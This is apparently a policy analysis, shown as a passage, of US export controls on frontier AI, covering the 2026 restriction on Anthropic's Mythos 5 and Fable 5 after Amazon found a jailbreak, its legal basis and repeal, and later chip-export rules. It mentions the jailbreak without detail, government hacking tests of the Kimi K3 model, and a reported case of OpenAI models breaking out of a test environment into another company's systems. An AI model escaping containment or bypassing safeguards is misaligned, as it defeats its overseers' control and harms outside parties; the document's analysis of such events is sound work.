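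Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained and that the model had done work that defenders need it to do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

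Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have obtained by working on the same weakness for longer. The government has published no technical evidence, so most of what the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which has the strongest interest in calling it minor.

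The White House may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to one person cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said officials did not raise this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls.

Reporting by the Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan summarise, supports the idea that trust had already broken down. Some weeks earlier, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other outlets identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut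 off the company's access when the government asked. According to the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable's launch.

A worry about who had Mythos would explain why Lutnick restricted both models. The jailbreak does not explain the restriction on Mythos 5, because Amazon had found the weakness in Fable's safeguards, and Mythos 5 mostly lacked those safeguards.

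### New tests and the end of the restrictions

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, where they met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say he had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for trusted partners. He removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed restricted, as did Mythos for everyone else. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

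Commerce released the less guarded product first, but only to users it had approved. This resembles the Glasswing programme, but with the government choosing the members.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of attempts and passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. But it also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming.

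CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", apparently meaning both versions. Anthropic did not say when CAISI tested the old ones. If the tests came before 12 June, Lutnick acted against the view of his own department's experts, or without asking them. If they came afterwards, Commerce restricted the models before learning that the danger was smaller than it had feared.

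On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, which suggests he thought the risks had changed. He added that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that officials had not explained which changes or assurances persuaded them.

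### The two legal grounds

Mayer Brown explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, one of the clauses that permit is-informed letters. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of an item when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or purposes in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the public record gives some factual support for such a finding, given what these models could reportedly do. Lutnick named the risk in his letter but gave no facts to support this.

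The clause is about particular countries, but Lutnick used it to impose a worldwide licence requirement, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent". Officials could reply that a product can be diverted to its real user through somebody else. For example, a Chinese intelligence service might open an account through a company in Brazil. That is a reason to look beyond China and Russia, but it hardly explains why a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's head office needed a licence to work on the safeguards that the government wanted repaired.

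### A model as a controlled item

Commerce can control only commodities, software and technology. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Anyone who calls an AI model "technology" should therefore be able to name that other item, and Lutnick did not. BIS's Diffusion Rule had controlled model weights but left open whether a model as a whole was technology. The June letter appears to be the first time Commerce treated a model itself as subject to control.

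Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered what the government might be controlling. The weights fit the law best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them.

Alternatively, the government could treat the model's answers as technology. An answer containing the information needed to build a cyberweapon might qualify, and sending it to a foreigner would then be an export. This would cover dangerous answers but not harmless ones, such as cooking advice. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably tell the two apart, and the parties disagreed about whether they could. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out another difficulty, which is that Lutnick restricted the models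 by name and did not mention their answers.

### Remote access as an export

The order was also new in treating use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken the opposite position in advisory opinions on cloud software, which were still on its website in June 2026.

The law on deemed exports raises the same problem, because it applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access is not one, because neither reveals the technology inside. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

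Commerce's best reply is probably that people with access to a model can gradually copy its abilities through distillation (training another model on its answers). Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation with reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet BIS leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export. The comparison gets weaker as distillation gets cheaper, but that would be a reason for BIS to change its rules, not evidence that the existing rules covered access.

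In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote. It also suggests that BIS lacked this power, but does not prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

Independent lawyers differ on how sound the letter's legal basis is. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", though he wrote before Bloomberg published the text. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He also doubted that it would survive a First Amendment challenge, because courts have treated published code as speech. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Anthropic could have tried to use the EAR's exclusion for published software by arguing that Fable was already in wide use.

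The letter was much narrower than the Diffusion Rule in the models it covered and much broader in what it restricted.

| | Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Foreign use through an app or API | Allowed | Licence needed |
| A US developer's permanent foreign staff in the United States | Exempt | Licence needed |
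| Moving weights to the developer's own secure data centre in Germany | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| Form | Published regulation | Private letter |

Enforcing ECCN 4E091 would therefore not have helped Lutnick stop remote use. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes the change as a move from controlling possession of a technology to controlling access to a capability. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to control access. BIS could use ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for new items, to publish the technical features that concern it, so every developer would know what the limit was.

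### The lawsuit

The only party to sue was a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada. It sued the United States in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 24 June 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable, which was "integral to building and operating its platform" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It asked the court to strike down the letter and forbid its enforcement, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which US sanctions law protects.

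Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and the court does not appear to have ruled. American courts generally decline to decide a dispute that has ended, which would leave the question of remote access open. They sometimes make an exception when the defendant could easily do the same thing again, and Legion could argue for one by citing Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he reserved the right to change his mind.

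### Questions from Congress

Four members of the House, two Democrats and two Republicans, had sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The questions, listed in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), cover most of what outsiders would need to know. The members asked for the test reports behind the decision and the names of those who prepared them. They also asked whether other available models had the same ability, when officials first raised their concerns with the developer, whether the developer had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the restriction.

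In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter had gone through no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal agreement to send an is-informed letter.

Kessler's explanation answers only part of the question from the four members, who had asked whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before it identified the models as an emerging technology. The explanation fits the military-intelligence clause, which exists for such letters, but not obviously the emerging-technology power, which Lutnick had also cited.

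Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed Kessler on Amazon's role. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called the White House, but said of the letter, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When Jayapal asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he replied that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models.

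Kessler did not say when officials evaluated the model. If they did it after Jassy's call, they had about a day. If they did it earlier, they had judged the model dangerous before they knew of the jailbreak and still let the launch go ahead. CAISI reportedly praised the safeguards, which makes either version harder to accept without seeing the evaluation.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, worried that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Ami Bera asked how officials could make the next laboratory cooperate with a voluntary process. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

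### Whether the warning caused the control

The timing strongly supports the first account, in which officials restrict a model because they learn it is dangerous. Jassy spoke to Bessent on Thursday, and Lutnick sent the letter on Friday. Anthropic had been selling Fable for three days without objection from the government. Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic changed the safeguards and CAISI tested them, which also fits this account.

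Some evidence suggests that officials would have worried about another company's model too. On 26 June a second developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, announced that it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners.

But there is also evidence for the second account, in which officials use new information to justify something they already wanted. The NSA reportedly wanted emergency controls before anyone found the jailbreak. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Sacks denied that the quarrel played any part, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the restriction as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon.

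Amazon's warning was probably the immediate trigger for the order, but it may not have been enough by itself. The same warning about a company that officials trusted might have led to a phone call and a fix made without publicity.

Officials had known for two months that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws, and they had let Anthropic give it to approved partners. In June they learned from the warning that the barrier between this ability and the public might be weaker than they had thought. A reporting system that recorded only what models can do, such as a list of test scores, would not have included this information.

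### Reporting duties and candour

The four-step argument begins with developers and testers reporting to the government in confidence. Here the ordinary channels, including the official tests before the launch, did not lead to a control. The control followed a conversation between an investor's chief executive and the Treasury secretary, outside any reporting procedure. The episode is therefore good evidence that specific information can lead to a restriction, but it does little to show that routine reports have that effect.

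It is unclear whether a duty to report would have changed the outcome. Amazon had told Anthropic first, so Anthropic would have had to pass the finding on to the government, along with its own tests of other models. Officials might then have started with more information than Jassy's account gave them, but the disagreement about how serious the finding was would have remained. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government of "significant" jailbreaks, but Anthropic still decides which ones are significant, and Sacks's complaint was about that judgement.

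Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a common scale to try to settle such questions in advance. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker must still do, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

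Some commentators think the affair taught developers to keep quiet. A forum essay, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, argues that Anthropic invited scrutiny by loudly advertising Mythos's hacking abilities. Scenarica's *The Kill Switch* gave a 35 percent chance that the government would keep its discretionary power and laboratories would disclose less about safety to avoid becoming its target. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said in an interview with Schneider (2026), *Emergency Pod*, that other companies must be wondering whether they too would get a letter once someone found a flaw in an equally powerful model.

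These are predictions, and what developers did next mostly suggests the opposite. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, computing power for official tests, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. In July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. That admission was more embarrassing than anything in Amazon's report. Neither case tests the predictions well, though, because Anthropic made its promises as it was getting its product back, and OpenAI had an outside victim who could have disclosed the incident first.

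A loss of candour would also be hard to detect, because a company can keep every promise to share its findings while searching less thoroughly for flaws or recording less of what it finds. A legal duty to report would make it riskier to hide a known weakness but would do little to make companies search for new ones.

Developers will draw different lessons depending on whose account they believe. In the government's account, Anthropic got into trouble because it dismissed a warning, so the safest course is to report problems early and fix them quickly. In Anthropic's account, a company can spend weeks testing a model with the government and still lose it in an afternoon over a minor finding, so openness offers little protection.

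The effect on outsiders may be greater. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its warning led to an 18-day shutdown of the company's best products. Some Amazon employees joked that their employer had "snitched". Investors and business partners who find a flaw now have a reason to tell only the developer, and competitors have a new reason to report flaws to the US government.

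## Chip controls set by estimates of the American lead

The Trump administration abandoned the control on model weights in May 2025 but kept the older controls on AI chips, which it has since tightened, relaxed and tightened again. Officials have usually explained these decisions by citing how far behind China is, and rarely by citing what any model can do. Knowledge of capabilities could still have changed the controls, as the second premise holds, but it would mostly have been knowledge of China's capabilities. A government acts on the perceived lead, which is its own estimate of how far ahead its AI or chips are, whether or not that estimate is right.

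### Five measures of a lead

An official who says the United States is ahead of China in AI may mean how well its models perform, how many months Chinese developers need to match them, how good its chips are, how many chips its companies produce, or how much total computing capacity it has. China can look close on one of these measures and far behind on another.

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

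The first figure below comes from a joint British and American test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The score for Huawei's chip is an outside estimate.

| Measure | Figures | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Model performance on a hard task | Kimi K3, a Chinese model, fully exploited 0 of 41 software flaws; the best US models averaged 20 | Far behind |
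| Months behind | The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the best closed ones by about four months (Epoch AI) | Close |
| Chip quality | TPP of about 12,500 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, 15,800 for the H200 and 36,000 for Nvidia's newer B200 | Close to the H200, far behind the B200 |
| Chip output in 2025 | At most 200,000 AI chips for Huawei, by an official US estimate; several million for Nvidia | Far behind |
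| Total computing capacity in early 2025 | 15 percent of the capacity in Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers was in China and 75 percent in the United States | One-fifth of the US total |

A gap in computing capacity can be converted roughly into time. Suppose that capacity grows fivefold a year, as the compute used to train frontier language models has. A country with 1/r of American capacity is then behind by:

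log(r) ÷ log(5) years

China would be one year behind the United States with a fifth of American computing capacity, and about 17 months behind with a tenth. Yet its best models seem to be only about four months behind. Chinese developers may be using their chips more efficiently, copying published methods or distilling American models. They may also be renting chips abroad, which a count of computers inside China would not include.

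None of these measures of the American lead shows by itself whether to tighten or loosen a control. If China is close, an official can argue that the controls have failed and only cost American companies sales, or that the United States needs to protect what remains of its lead. If China is far behind, the controls may be working, or the United States may be able to sell more without much risk.

### A fixed distance or the largest possible lead

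In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a change in American policy (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had used a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

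To keep a rival a fixed distance behind, officials estimate the performance of the best American chips and allow sales only of chips that trail them by at least that distance. The threshold rises as American chips improve. Suppose the best chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 36,000, performance doubles every two years and officials want a four-year lead. They would allow sales of chips with a TPP of up to 9,000 now and up to 18,000 in two years.

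Officials who want to keep the largest possible lead set the threshold at the level where chips become useful for advanced AI and leave it there. With a threshold of 4,800, the best American chip in this example would be 7.5 times as powerful as the best one China could buy, and two years later it would be 15 times as powerful.

A fixed-distance policy needs frequent new estimates, including estimates of the rival's own chips, because a limit far below what the rival can already make protects little. This makes the policy more responsive to evidence but also easier to manipulate, because anyone who wants to sell a particular chip has a reason to argue that the rival is about to match it.

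Sullivan's policy needs fewer estimates, but it still requires estimating how chip limits will affect the lead over time, which is very hard. A strict limit gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and their money helps Huawei improve its chips. The policy that produces the largest lead this year may therefore not produce the largest lead in ten years, and Sullivan didn't specify a period.

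### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, BIS restricted exports to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, which many laboratories used to train their models, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS seems to have chosen a leading product of the time and set the limits just low enough to cover it.

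Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of the A100 for China that processed data just as fast but exchanged it at only 400 gigabytes per second, which put it outside the control. A year later, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 controls to close this gap. It dropped the data-rate test and kept the 4,800 threshold. It also limited performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area, so that companies could not get around the threshold by selling smaller chips for buyers to combine.

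As Sullivan's policy implied, BIS left the main threshold unchanged while Nvidia's best chips improved severalfold. It tightened the rule in 2023 because Nvidia had designed a chip to fall outside it, which officials could learn from the company's catalogue.

The dates also make it unlikely that reports about frontier models caused the control. BIS issued the first chip rule almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and more than a year before the government required developers to report on their models. Officials expected AI to matter to armies and intelligence services, but that was a general expectation about the technology. Sullivan had announced the policy before any developer had to report a dangerous capability.

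### The H20 restriction and its reversal

Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. Its TPP was about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the limits applied to a chip of its density, so it was weak for training. But it could read data from its memory at four terabytes per second, faster than Nvidia's much more powerful H100. Memory speed matters when a model answers questions, because the chip must keep fetching the model's weights and the text so far.

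On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, citing the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia disclosed this the following week and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments it could no longer use.

This may be the best example of a chip control that followed a new understanding of AI. DeepSeek had published R1 in January, and reasoning models like it use much more compute on each answer than earlier models did. Officials who noticed this had reason to worry about a chip that was good at producing answers, even if its TPP was low. But officials did not give this explanation. They cited Chinese supercomputers, for which BIS had restricted chips since 2022.

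In July, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would get licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the sales to a trade deal over Chinese magnets made from rare earths, metals that many industries need. In August, Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip.

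The H20 was as useful in July as it had been in April. Lutnick's ranking of it as Nvidia's fourth-best chip did reflect a perceived American lead, since it implied that the chip was far enough behind the best to sell safely. But the reversal came from changes in the trade talks, as Nvidia's range had not changed enough in three months to explain it.

### Two estimates of Huawei's output

Officials also had to judge what Chinese companies would use if they couldn't buy from Nvidia. The main alternative was Huawei's Ascend series. In June 2025, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House subcommittee that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. He warned against complacency, because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

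Bloomberg reported in December that the White House had concluded Huawei could make a few million Ascend 910C chips in 2026, far more than officials had estimated six months earlier. The only source for this, an unnamed person familiar with the discussions, also said officials thought that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system that links 384 of its chips, performed about as well as an Nvidia system with 72 of its newer Blackwell chips.

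The two estimates cover different years, so both could be right, but output would have to grow at least tenfold. Outside analysts doubted that Huawei could get enough of the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, which the United States also controls. The comparison of systems is fair on raw performance, but by outside estimates Huawei's system used about four times as much electricity as Nvidia's and more than five times as many chips. China has plenty of electricity but is short of advanced chips, so the system's performance is a poor guide to how much total capacity Huawei can supply.

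### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis published by JD Supra (2026). The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20.

Bloomberg's source said Trump had decided the sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems. American customers would keep exclusive access to newer chips, and officials expected this to preserve a lead of about 18 months. The approach closely resembled the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected. If the account is accurate, the perceived American lead was a reason to loosen a chip control.

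The fee suggests another motive, because it does not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military. Under the arrangement, Nvidia routed the chips through the United States so that the government could collect a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the decision into a rule. It moved applications to export chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 2022 threshold. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set this limit with a specific product in mind too, this time to allow its export.

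Exporters had to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers would not have to wait longer for chips because of the sales;
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau would not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory would test the chips before they left the country;
- the buyer would screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

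BIS wrote that these conditions were meant to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Taken literally, this would let China match the United States. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS referred to the need to maintain American "technological superiority", but did not say how large a lead would be enough. The rule's only numerical limit on relative quantities is the 50 percent cap, which applies to each product separately and does not count the chips Huawei makes or those China already has.

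The rule was also stricter for Chinese companies' data centres abroad than for those in China. H200 exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai could get a case-by-case review, but BIS kept a presumption of denial for exports to the same company's data centre in Malaysia.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved exports or transfers of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report described in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two companies the Pentagon has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

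The importance of that total depends on which estimate of Huawei's output is right. The approved chips would have had more than five times the computing power of 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, but only a little over half that of two million. If the lower estimate is right, BIS had approved a huge increase in China's supply of chips, but if the higher one is right, Chinese companies would have had most of their computing power even without the approval.

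Accounts differ on how carefully officials reviewed the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. But Huamani and Rugaber report that a BIS spokesperson stressed that the January rule set extra national security requirements for applicants. Nvidia said the process took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions.

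### Whether sales keep China dependent

Supporters of the H200 sales argued that selling chips could protect the American lead. Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's programming tools. If Chinese developers keep doing so, Huawei earns less and fewer engineers learn its products, while Nvidia earns revenue it can spend on research. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Kessler said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

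This argument is plausible for companies that can choose freely between suppliers. Rewriting software for a different chip is expensive, and a company with enough Nvidia chips might never do it. But Chinese laboratories can use the chips as soon as they install them, while any delay to Huawei would take years to appear. And as long as chips are scarce, companies will buy from both suppliers, so a sale by Nvidia need not take one from Huawei.

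The argument also assumes that China will accept dependence. By January 2026, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a headline cited in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). A government that wants its own chip industry can discourage purchases, as Beijing has done. Beijing had good reason to do so, because Washington had banned the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months, and no buyer could be sure that the H200 would stay available.

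Those who favoured stricter limits wanted to deny Chinese laboratories computing power while the American lead was still large. Their case is strongest if advanced AI is likely to be decisive within a few years, because Huawei would have too little time to catch up. If the competition lasts for decades, the argument for keeping China dependent on American chips looks better. People who agreed on the size of the current lead could therefore still disagree about whether to sell China the H200.

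### Government tests of Chinese models

The government had better evidence about Chinese models than about Huawei's factories, because CAISI could test the models directly. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, in which the best American models were ahead on most tests. It published another evaluation on 12 December, four days after Trump's H200 announcement, which included a test of how closely models followed the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, using an enlarged set of the questions it had put to DeepSeek's models (CAISI, 2025). Officials may have seen the results before the H200 decision, but Bloomberg's account of that decision is about Huawei's hardware.

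CAISI's most informative published test was of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the model's hacking ability and published their results on 23 July, a few days before the weights were due.

One of their two main tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets partial credit for reaching intermediate stages, such as crashing the program or reading memory it should not be able to read. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

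Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking as of June. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

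UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading models, but called the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise the model for setting off alarms and deliberately included a route for the attack. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, although the models ranked in the same order on both tests.

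The testers switched off system-level safeguards on the American closed models to measure their maximum capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore understates the practical danger of Kimi K3 relative to American products. American models are more capable than Kimi K3, but they refuse many hacking requests from ordinary users, while Kimi K3 does not refuse such requests from anyone who downloads it.

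Officials could use the results to support different policies. One could say that China was well behind, so the chip controls were working and should continue. Another could say the gap was wide enough to allow more sales. A third might point out that Kimi K3 had beaten GLM-5.2, released only the month before, and that China was improving quickly.

There is no public sign that any of these tests changed a control. The UK AISI and CAISI assessment did not mention export controls. BIS did not restrict Chinese models or revise a chip threshold in the weeks that followed, and when it issued a new chip rule in November, it gave other reasons. A confidential briefing might have had more influence than the published scores. Such a test is also hard to turn into a chip threshold, because it shows that a model is weak at hacking but not whether better chips would have made it stronger, or which chips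 Moonshot used.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, BIS published a rule on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in other countries. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. BIS had long treated renting computing power as a service outside export law. It now controlled the chips according to what the data centre would do with them. It did not declare the rental itself an export, whereas its June letter to Anthropic had declared the use of a model to be one. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), describes the change as narrowing BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it.

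A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the ultimate parent of the company using the computing power is based there. BIS reviews applications case by case. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12,000,000, counted across facilities that are networked to work as one.

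That is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Dividing by 16, for 16-bit numbers, gives the number of operations per second:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion = 7.5 × 10^17

At that speed, a customer would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the Diffusion Rule's threshold for model weights. The same customer could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, in 51 days. Real training runs take longer because chips never reach their theoretical peak. The limit BIS set is therefore well below what a frontier laboratory would need. With a low limit, a Chinese company can't easily assemble a large cluster from many rentals that each stay just under it.

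The 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent would have had a combined TPP nearly 200 times the limit. BIS could defend the difference for Blackwell chips, which overseas data centres may have and which it does not let companies sell to China, but the rule also covers rented H200s. BIS can therefore hardly have based both policies on one estimate of how much computing power is dangerous in Chinese hands.

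If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit after it receives the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, saying they do not pose the same threat.

BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher than normal risk that buyers would pass the chips on. The requirement applies regardless of who will use the chips, but it exempts companies headquartered in the United States, or with an American parent, if the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft could receive chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one.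 BIS can add other countries to the list, and it threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties including import restrictions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its limits on data centres would make it harder for companies based in Macau and the embargoed countries to use American chips to train "advanced SI models". "SI", short for "super intelligence", is the agencies' new name for AI, so the phrase is not evidence that officials had raised their estimate of what models could do.

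### The scandal behind the rule

BIS released the rule days after a scandal at Nvidia. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after news reports of an alleged affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected the executive of spying for China. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that AP could not independently confirm the reports about Huang's relationships.

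The US government was already investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between the two companies (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Megaspeed said it took its duty to follow US export law "extremely seriously". It also said Huang had left in 2025, and it hired outside lawyers to lead an internal investigation (PBS News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026).

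Several news organisations connect the rule to these events. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that Huang's exit had increased concern about China renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, had publicly complained the week before that Commerce was slow to put export controls on Megaspeed, an unusually open criticism of another cabinet member.

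The scandal probably influenced when BIS acted more than it influenced the basic idea of the rule. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* called the rule "long-awaited" while officials were still completing it, and suggested that it could help Commerce answer its critics. Officials already wanted to close the gap, and for a few days in November leaving it open was very damaging.

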